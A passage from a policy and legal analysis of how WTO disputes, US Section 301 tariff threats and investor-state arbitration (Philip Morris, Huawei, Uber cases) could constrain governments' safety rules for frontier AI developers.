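He counts 47 concerns about digital products raised in the committee up to mid-2025. China raised 14 of the 16 directed at the EU, and none of the 47 had become a dispute. The draft that China criticized also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether the duties on frontier developers comply with WTO law. China's objections in May 2026 concerned EU bills on cybersecurity and industrial policy (Feng 2026, in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial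 Accelerator Act*).

### What a developer could expect from a WTO case

Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a developer would have to convince its own government that a complaint is worth years of work and diplomatic strain. Howse and Horn note that the biotech industry was very much behind the GM litigation, but that companies such as Monsanto never appeared before the panel, which could not call them as witnesses or make them disclose what they knew about the risks. An AI developer could similarly benefit from a case without having to reveal its own safety tests.

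A government that loses before a WTO panel can also block the ruling by appealing it. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has refused to allow new appointments, and a panel ruling under appeal is not binding. The EU and China have both joined a group of WTO members that accept arbitration as a substitute, so a Chinese case against the AI Act could still end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined, so if it sued the EU, either side could leave the case unresolved by appealing a loss.

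Even a binding WTO ruling would not compensate a developer for past losses, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. Suppose a country unlawfully kept a foreign model off its market for three years, costing the developer $300 million in sales, and then withdrew the restriction by the WTO's deadline. The developer would receive nothing, and its government would have no right to retaliate.

The slow pace of WTO disputes matters more for AI than it did for crops. The complainants in *EC–Biotech* waited more than three years for a ruling. A GM seed could still have a market after that long, but a frontier AI developer would have replaced its model several times. A government that wants faster results has a strong incentive to threaten tariffs on its own authority.

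## Canada's digital services tax and the use of tariff threats

A tariff threat can make a government drop a policy within days. In June 2025 Canada gave up a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, although no court or tribunal had ruled against the tax.

### The tax Canada dropped

Canada's Parliament passed the digital services tax in June 2024. The tax was 3% of a company's revenue from Canadian users through online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data. It applied only to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, and only to Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million a year. A company with C$1 billion of such revenue would have owed C$29.4 million a year. The tax applied retroactively from 2022, so the first payment, due on June 30, 2025, covered three years.

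According to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), the government wanted to tax revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadians and that might otherwise go untaxed. It had always preferred an international agreement, and adopted the tax while talks on one continued.

The tax applied to companies of any nationality, but most of the large payers were American. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained to Washington that the tax singled out US companies. In August 2024 the Biden administration asked Canada for formal consultations under the USMCA, the first step toward a dispute panel, but never requested one.

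On Friday, June 27, 2025, Trump ended all trade talks with Canada and threatened a new tariff, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025). Late on Sunday, Canada announced that it would repeal its digital services tax and halt the collection due the next day. The two governments then agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by July 21. They missed that date, and the Office of the US Trade Representative lists new tariffs on Canada in July 2026.

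France has kept a similar 3% tax since 2019. The first Trump administration investigated it and announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne, as Feng Difan (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. France has probably been able to keep its tax because it is less exposed to US tariffs than Canada is. Canada sells about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while France sells a much smaller share there and negotiates on trade as part of the EU.

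### Why a tax is easier to trade than a safety rule

Canada could compare the tax's revenue with the dollar cost of a tariff. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada exported more than C$500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so even a 5% tariff on all of them would have cost importers around C$25 billion a year. Canada could also bring the tax back later and lose only the revenue from the years without it.

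A government cannot make this calculation for a rule meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk, because nobody knows how much the rule lowers the risk. Some governments would refuse to bargain over public safety. Others might give up a safety rule more readily than a tax, because a tariff hurts exporters immediately, while the rule protects against a disaster that may never happen even without it. The Canadian case is therefore good evidence of how fast a tariff threat can work, but weaker evidence that one would work against a safety rule.

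### How a Section 301 case works

Trump's threat to Canada did not depend on an investigation. Section 301 sets out a more formal procedure:

1. A company or trade group petitions USTR, which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also open a case itself.
2. USTR asks the foreign government for consultations and invites public comments. It usually holds a hearing. If the complaint rests on a trade agreement, it must also use that agreement's dispute procedure.
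3. USTR decides whether the foreign measure meets the statute's test, normally within 12 months.
4. If it does, USTR can impose tariffs, charge fees on foreign services or restrict them, suspend trade concessions, or negotiate a settlement. It normally acts within 30 days but can wait up to 180 more.

Under Section 301, USTR must generally act against a foreign measure that violates a trade agreement. It may also act against one that burdens US commerce and is either discriminatory or "unreasonable", and a measure can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty. An AI safety law could therefore comply with WTO rules and still lead to retaliation.

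A company can take part by filing the petition, sending evidence or testifying. In a current case about German drug prices, USTR opened the investigation itself in June 2026, gave interested parties until August 10 to comment and scheduled a hearing for September 22. But the company does not control the outcome, because its government can settle for something else, such as lower tariffs on cars, and importers who would pay the new duties can argue against them at the same hearing.

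The process can move much faster than the statute requires. USTR opened 60 investigations into forced labor on March 12, 2026, announced its findings on June 2 and took action on July 23.

### The Supreme Court limits emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump imposed many of his tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The law lets the president "regulate" imports, but the law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Court distinguished this from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

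The ruling removed the legal basis for the "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner. The administration announced replacements within hours, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It still has several other laws to use:

| Law | Ground for a tariff | Main limit | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Serious balance-of-payments problem | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it | 10% on most imports, until July |
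| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Threat to national security | Investigation by Commerce | Up to 50% on steel and aluminum |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | Unfair foreign practice | Investigation and consultations | Forced-labor tariffs on about 60 economies |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | Discrimination against US commerce | 50% | Tariffs on Canada |

The ruling makes a sudden tariff over one foreign law harder to impose, because the president must now base it on one of these grounds. It also makes Section 301 more important. Townsend, Lo and colleagues expected the cases opened in March to produce replacements for the lost tariffs (*Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming*, 2026). Section 301 does not cap tariff rates, and a foreign government that expects a tariff in five months may still prefer to negotiate now.

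### Pressure on Europe's digital laws

On February 21, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum on foreign taxes and fines that affect American technology companies. In it, he told the US Trade Representative to scrutinize the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act as well as European digital taxes, Steptoe reports. The EU and the United States reached a trade deal that July, but their joint statement in August mentioned neither act and committed both sides only to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" (PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025)).

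In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered a deal on steel and aluminum tariffs if Europe loosened its technology rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

USTR made its most specific threat in December, days after the Commission fined X. It said US law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services, and named European companies that had benefited from access to the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French AI developer Mistral, the software company SAP and the delivery company DHL among them. USTR also warned countries outside Europe against following an "EU-style strategy", according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy*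 (2025).

The two sides then held talks. In April 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Washington was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF argued that the United States should prepare a Section 301 case to use if the talks failed.

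In a letter reported on July 21, members of Congress asked for a Section 301 investigation (Stanciuc (2026), *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On July 23 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley (2026), *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Google thanked the administration for its engagement. The National Foreign Trade Council, a US business group, supported the threats and said "these are not idle threats" (NFTC (2026)).

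USTR does not appear to have opened the case. It announced no investigation of European digital rules in its press releases up to November 19. The March investigations that covered the EU concerned forced labor and excess industrial capacity. In an October release, USTR still referred to a US–EU "détente".

The main tariff threats did not name the AI Act. The February memorandum and the December post do not mention it, and Greer's statement on the Google fine names only the Digital Markets Act (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). But American diplomats lobbied against the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice, which the Commission nevertheless published in July.

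### What Europe changed, and why

The EU made its clearest concession in the August 2025 joint statement, when it promised not to adopt network usage fees. These fees would have made large online services pay European telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The EU made the promise in a trade deal negotiated under threat of tariffs, so the link to American pressure is hard to dispute. But the EU had never adopted such fees, so it gave up only the option of introducing them.

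In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. American pressure may have made the delay more attractive, but Europe had enough reasons of its own. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had criticized the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024, before Trump won the election. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European companies had asked for a pause.

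It is harder to explain why the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. The announcement came in the same week that Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

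The EU may also have softened its enforcement. Euronews (2026) observed in April that the EU had begun to stress cooperation with Washington rather than fines on technology companies. This kind of regulatory chill is hard to measure because a fine that the Commission never proposes leaves no public record.

Despite the threats, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, and Google €2.95 billion that September in an advertising case. After Trump reacted to the July 2026 fine, the Commission welcomed talks but insisted on its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers took effect on schedule nine days later.

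Europe can resist partly because it can retaliate. It can withdraw the tariff cuts it gave American goods if the United States breaks the 15% ceiling on most European exports (the European Commission's *The EU-US trade deal*), and a 2023 law lets it respond to economic coercion with its own restrictions. It has also avoided escalation. A week after Trump's announcement, it indefinitely extended the suspension of its existing countermeasures (the European Commission's *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States*, 2026).

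### Which safety rules would be easy to trade away?

A rule is easier to attack as discriminatory if American companies bear nearly all its cost. Canada's digital services tax was vulnerable for this reason, even though its wording did not single out American companies. The EU AI Act's duties on frontier models also fall mainly on American developers, but the charge of discrimination is weaker because the duties can also apply to Mistral and to Chinese developers that sell in Europe.

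A rule that depends on one official's discretion is also more exposed to tariff threats than one that requires every developer to publish a report by a fixed date. Canada's finance minister stopped collecting the digital services tax before Parliament had repealed it. The European Commission cannot repeal the AI Act without the European Parliament and the member states, but it can choose which developers to investigate and how much to fine them.

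A developer has much more reason to ask Washington for help when it faces a large fine or an order to withdraw a model than when it has to publish a safety plan. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, any fine may be two years away, but an order affecting a model on the market could cause a trade dispute much sooner.

Demands for access to a model would also be contentious. Greer called two recent Commission measures on Google's Android and Search a "de facto forced technology transfer". He could say the same if the AI Office demanded a developer's source code. He would have less to object to if the office tested the model through prompts or on the developer's premises.

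A government with test results can defend a restriction to its own exporters as well as to Washington. Danish farmers or German carmakers facing a retaliatory tariff would want to know what danger justified the restriction. Documented evidence that an AI model can break into hospital networks is a better answer than a general appeal to precaution.

### When Washington restricts the models itself

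After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the European Commission in turn raised the issue of discrimination, saying such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026). The AI Act, by contrast, applies the same duties to developers from every country.

This makes it harder for Washington to argue that holding back a dangerous model is unfair in principle, because European officials could point out that the United States has done so itself. But Section 301 does not require consistency, and USTR could say that an export control protects national security while a European fine takes money from American companies.

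The order also showed that the United States can put pressure on other countries without tariffs. If it can cut off foreign access to the best models, it could offer access in return for looser rules. There is no evidence that it has tried this, but a country whose hospitals and banks depended on an American model would find the threat of losing it hard to ignore. The country's safety regulators might lose access too, as Britain's did in June.

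The two governments are least likely to clash if both restrict the same model because of the same danger. The harder case is a model that passes the US review but that the Commission then wants withdrawn. Washington would probably say that its agencies had already found the model safe enough, but the Commission might be unable to check because the US hacking benchmark is classified.

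## Philip Morris, Huawei and claims by foreign investors

Under an investment treaty, a developer can claim money from a foreign government without its own government's help. Tobacco and telecoms companies have brought such claims against rules that governments justified on public health or security grounds. No frontier AI developer appears to have done so.

### From treaty to award

In an investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors and usually offer in advance to arbitrate disputes with them. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Each side normally picks one arbitrator, and they try to agree on a third to preside.

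The tribunal decides whether the claimant is a foreign investor with an investment that the treaty covers, whether the state broke the treaty and, if so, how much it owes. A losing party can ask a new ICSID panel to annul the award for serious faults, such as corruption or the tribunal exceeding its powers, but not for an ordinary legal mistake. ICSID's member states must enforce an award of money as if their own courts had ordered it.

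Two claims matter most for safety rules. **Indirect expropriation** occurs when the state destroys most of an investment's value but leaves the investor's ownership intact, much like the taking that xAI alleges in California. Investors use the vaguer guarantee of **fair and equitable treatment** against decisions that are arbitrary or discriminatory, deny them a fair procedure, or break an official promise.

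### Uruguay's cigarette packets

In 2008 Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variety, which stopped companies from selling "gold" or "blue" versions that smokers might think were safer. The next year it enlarged health warnings from 50% to 80% of the packet. Philip Morris had to withdraw 7 of its 13 products. In February 2010 it filed a claim under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, asking for about $25 million and the repeal of both rules, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016).

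The tribunal dismissed every claim in July 2016. It rejected the expropriation claim unanimously, partly because Philip Morris could still sell cigarettes in Uruguay. The arbitrators also relied on a state's "police powers", the principle that a government owes no compensation for ordinary regulation that is proportionate, non-discriminatory and made in good faith. The treaty did not mention this principle, but the tribunal held that it is part of customary international law.

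Two of the three arbitrators gave Uruguay wide discretion on fair treatment. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), a case study from a sustainable development institute, explains that Uruguay's rules only had to be a reasonable attempt to deal with a real health problem. Uruguay did not have to prove that the rules had reduced smoking. It also did not need its own studies, because the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty had already established much of the evidence.

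The third arbitrator, Gary Born, accepted that Uruguay could regulate tobacco but thought the single-variety rule was arbitrary, because it had no logical connection to Uruguay's aim and the tobacco treaty did not call for it. He also thought Uruguay had denied Philip Morris justice, because two of its highest courts had contradicted each other and left the company with no further appeal.

Few if any other countries had a single-variety rule. But ICSID's *Award* (2016) finds that a state can be the first to adopt a rule without breaking its promise of fair treatment, as long as the rule has a rational basis and does not discriminate. This finding is the part of the case most useful to a government that wants to restrict frontier models before other countries do.

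It is less clear that a tribunal would be as lenient about the evidence. Nobody in the case disputed that smoking kills, and IISD asks whether other tribunals would give states the same freedom where scientists agree less. A 2010 case about lindane, a pesticide that Canada had phased out, suggests they might. The American manufacturer, Chemtura, argued that the science did not justify the phase-out, but the tribunal said it was not its job to second-guess regulators' scientific judgment.

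Philip Morris had to pay the costs of the arbitration and $7 million toward Uruguay's legal bill. That was 70% of the bill, according to the case summary *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A*, so Uruguay still had to pay about $3 million even though it won the case.

### Australia and the company that moved too late

Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colors from cigarette packets. Philip Morris's Australian business belonged to a Swiss company at the time, and Switzerland had no investment treaty with Australia. In February 2011 the group transferred the business to Philip Morris Asia in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. Philip Morris Asia began its claim that year.

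In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case. It held that a company abuses its rights if it restructures to gain treaty protection for a dispute it can already foresee. The tribunal therefore never decided whether plain packaging was fair.

An AI developer can legitimately hold a foreign data center through a subsidiary in a country with a favorable investment treaty, but it has to set up that structure before a dispute is foreseeable. A developer that reorganizes after a government publishes a bill on frontier models would face the same objection that Philip Morris did.

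### Huawei and the Swedish 5G ban

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sold network equipment in Sweden for about 20 years. In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator barred operators from using new Huawei or ZTE equipment in the central functions of their 5G networks. It also told them to remove any already there by January 2025. The regulator relied on an assessment by Sweden's security police and armed forces. A Swedish court suspended the ban in November 2020, but a higher court reinstated it five weeks later, and an appeals court eventually upheld it (TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*).

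Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) alleges unfair treatment, expropriation and favoritism toward Swedish companies, which include its main rival, Ericsson. Huawei estimated its lost revenue at 5.2 billion kronor (about €520 million) for 2021 to 2025 alone. It argues that Sweden never explained the supposed threat and that its equipment had caused no security incident in Sweden. Ericsson's chief executive had also criticized the ban.

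In its preliminary objections, Sweden argued that the treaty did not protect Huawei's Swedish company, because Huawei held it through a Dutch one, and that Huawei never had a right to supply 5G networks. The tribunal refused to hear these objections separately, for reasons given in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023), without deciding whether they were correct. The main hearing took place in London in late 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 20, 2025, as the deadline for submissions. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a UN list of cases, describes the claim as pending, but the entry may be out of date. No award appears to be public.

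The case therefore does not yet show how much evidence a state needs for a security ban. Two earlier cases about an Indian satellite project are more informative. India canceled a contract to lease satellite spectrum to Devas, saying that it needed the spectrum for the military and other public uses. In 2016, one tribunal accepted that a security exception in the treaty covered the part of the spectrum reserved for military needs, which was 60% of the total, but held that India had expropriated the rest. In 2017, another tribunal ruled on Deutsche Telekom's claim over the same cancellation and found that India had not shown that the cancellation was necessary for its security.

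A company ordered to remove equipment may do better under national law. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that a Copenhagen court awarded damages to the operator TDC NET because an order to remove Huawei equipment had gone beyond regulation. TDC NET did not need an investment treaty. A similar claim might suit a company that the government orders to remove an AI model it has already installed.

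### Uber's letter to Colombia

On December 20, 2019, Colombia's competition authority ordered Uber to stop offering its app and told telecoms companies to block it. Ten days later, Uber sent the president its *Notice of Dispute under the United States-Colombia Trade Promotion Agreement* (2019), complaining that rival apps could continue to operate and that the authority had acted on a lawsuit filed too late. Reuters' *Uber ready to take dispute with Colombia to international arbitration* reports that the company put its damages above $250 million.

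Uber owned few physical assets in Colombia. In its letter, Uber listed as investments its local marketing company, its trademark, its right to license the app, and its contracts with riders and drivers. A chatbot company could similarly list its subscribers, local office and software.

Uber left Colombia at the end of January 2020 and returned within weeks with a different model, in which customers rented a car with a driver. That June a Bogotá court overturned the order because the original lawsuit had been filed too late. Uber does not appear to have started the arbitration, so no tribunal tested its list of investments. The court's decision explains the end of the ban better than Uber's threat of arbitration does.

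### Where an American developer could claim

Most of the governments likely to regulate frontier models have no investment treaty with the United States:

| Host | Can a US company claim directly? |
|---|---|
| EU institutions | No |
| Nine EU members, including Poland, Romania and the Czech Republic | Yes, under treaties from the 1990s |
| Other EU members, including Ireland, France and Germany | No |
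| United Kingdom, Japan, India, United Arab Emirates | No |
| Canada | No, since the right to claim under NAFTA's old rules expired in 2023 |
| Mexico | Yes, but usually not for unfair treatment or indirect expropriation |
| South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Colombia, Peru | Yes, under trade agreements |

The treaties with the nine EU members could help foreign investors challenge a national measure, such as a Polish order to close a data center. They would not help against a fine under the AI Act, because the European Commission imposes the fine and the EU is not a party to the treaties.

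A US developer might bring a claim through a subsidiary in another country. A Singaporean subsidiary could claim against Britain, for example, because the two countries have an investment treaty. An EU subsidiary would be a poor choice for a claim against another EU country, since EU law forbids such arbitrations. In the Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award*, four EU investors therefore lost the benefit of an award against Poland, while a Swiss investor in the same case kept it.

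An American company cannot use any of these treaties against the United States, because they protect only investors from the other country. Anthropic therefore could not have brought an investment claim over the June 2026 order, but its foreign shareholders might have. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, invested in Anthropic in 2023, and the US–Korea trade agreement protects shareholdings. But that agreement has a much stronger security exception than the WTO's. If the United States invokes it, the tribunal must accept that it applies.

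### What counts as an investment or a promise

A data center clearly counts as an investment, because the developer has bought land and machines, committed money for years and taken a risk. Selling access to a model from servers in another country is ordinary trade and probably does not count. In 2013 a tribunal rejected a claim by Apotex, a Canadian drug company, over its applications to sell medicines in the United States. Apotex made the drugs in Canada, and the arbitrators treated it as an exporter with no investment in the United States.

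A license is harder to classify as an investment, because recent US treaties cover licenses only if they give the holder rights that local law protects. A permit to operate a data center for 20 years would probably qualify, but an application to release a model would not. A license that the regulator may withdraw whenever it finds a new danger gives the developer little basis for a claim.

An investor that has relied on a government's promise can argue that breaking it is unfair. The Uruguay tribunal held that general laws are not a promise that the law will stay the same, and that tobacco companies should have expected stricter rules. Frontier developers should probably expect stricter rules too, since several have publicly warned that their own products could cause a catastrophe.

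A foreign investor has a stronger claim if the government made it a specific commitment. In 2005 Methanex, a Canadian company, lost a claim over California's ban on a gasoline additive that had polluted drinking water. The tribunal said that a nondiscriminatory rule for a public purpose is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to adopt it. A signed agreement that a developer may train models of any size for ten years might count as such a promise, but a minister's speech welcoming AI investment would not. Governments competing for data centers should sign such an agreement only if it includes an exception for safety.

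### A halted training run

Suppose a US developer owns a $4 billion data center in a country that has a modern investment treaty with the United States. Halfway through a training run, tests show that the model can break into hospital networks. The government orders the developer to stop training, and lets it resume six months later with better safeguards.

The expropriation claim would almost certainly fail. The developer still owns the site and can use it to run finished models for customers. If the order cut the site's market value from $4 billion to $3.8 billion, the 5% loss would be far short of the near-total loss that tribunals usually require. Under recent US treaties, nondiscriminatory safety rules are expropriation only in "rare circumstances".

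The developer would do better to claim unfair treatment. It might value its losses like this:

| Loss | Amount claimed | Likely response if the developer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training capacity worth $100 million a month, which earned only $70 million a month from other work | $180 million | Mostly recoverable |
| Restarting the run | $20 million | Recoverable |
| Six months of profit from the delayed model, at $150 million a month | $900 million | Mostly too speculative |

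The tribunal would try to put the developer in the position it would have been in without the breach. But it would be reluctant to award profits from a model that nobody had finished or sold. Some of those profits would also have gone to the parent company in the United States rather than to the investment in the host country. And claiming both the full value of the training capacity and the profits it would have produced would count part of the loss twice. A developer that claimed $1.1 billion and won might therefore receive closer to $200 million.

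The government's main defense would be that it acted reasonably to protect the public, and the test results would support that defense. The defense would be much weaker if the government had let a domestic company continue an equally dangerous run, refused to show the developer the results, or given in to local pressure. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), Mexico refused to renew the permit of a Spanish-owned hazardous waste site after local protests. The tribunal found that the site posed no serious danger and ordered Mexico to pay $5.5 million.

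Many treaties also have a security exception, whose strength depends on its wording. Without one, the government could plead necessity under customary international law, but it would have to prove that the order was the only way to avoid a grave and imminent danger. Tribunals disagreed about whether even Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 met this test.

An arbitration claim would not restart the training run. Recent US treaties forbid a tribunal to suspend the measure an investor is challenging, and the award would probably come years after the model was obsolete. A developer that wanted to resume training quickly would go to a local court or negotiate.

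### Do governments hold back?

Investors can also influence governments without winning a case, an effect known as regulatory chill. New Zealand is the best-known example. In February 2013 its government announced that it would adopt plain packaging for tobacco, but would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's law before bringing its own into force. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris lost its arbitration against Australia, and it took effect in 2018. New Zealand passed its law before the WTO ruled on a separate case against Australia, which suggests that the arbitration mattered more.

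A few months after Philip Morris filed its claim against Uruguay, the government said it would soften its rules. It later changed its mind, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for its defense.

A dispute in Germany is a clearer example of a government weakening a rule. In 2009 Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company, claimed $1.4 billion over conditions Hamburg had attached to permits for a coal-fired power station. The parties settled in 2011, and Hamburg loosened the limits on the plant's use of river water. Vattenfall later claimed €4.7 billion over Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants. Germany paid €1.425 billion to end that case in 2021, according to UNCTAD, but the closures went ahead. Germany's constitutional court had also said that the energy companies were entitled to compensation, so the treaty claim was only part of the reason Germany paid.

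Broader studies have had mixed results. In a 2014 thesis at the London School of Economics, Christine Côté found no clear evidence that investment treaties had discouraged health, safety and environmental rules. In 2020 the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke found that governments tended to delay tobacco rules while companies were challenging the same kinds of rules elsewhere and the outcome was uncertain. Her finding fits New Zealand's behavior and suggests that chill may be temporary. However, neither kind of study can easily detect rules that officials never proposed.

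For frontier AI, this risk is probably greatest in smaller countries that host large data centers and have a treaty with the owner's home country. A legal bill like Uruguay's, about $10 million, would be trivial for a leading developer but could matter to a small regulator. If a government also waited three and a half years, as New Zealand did, its rule would not cover several generations of models.
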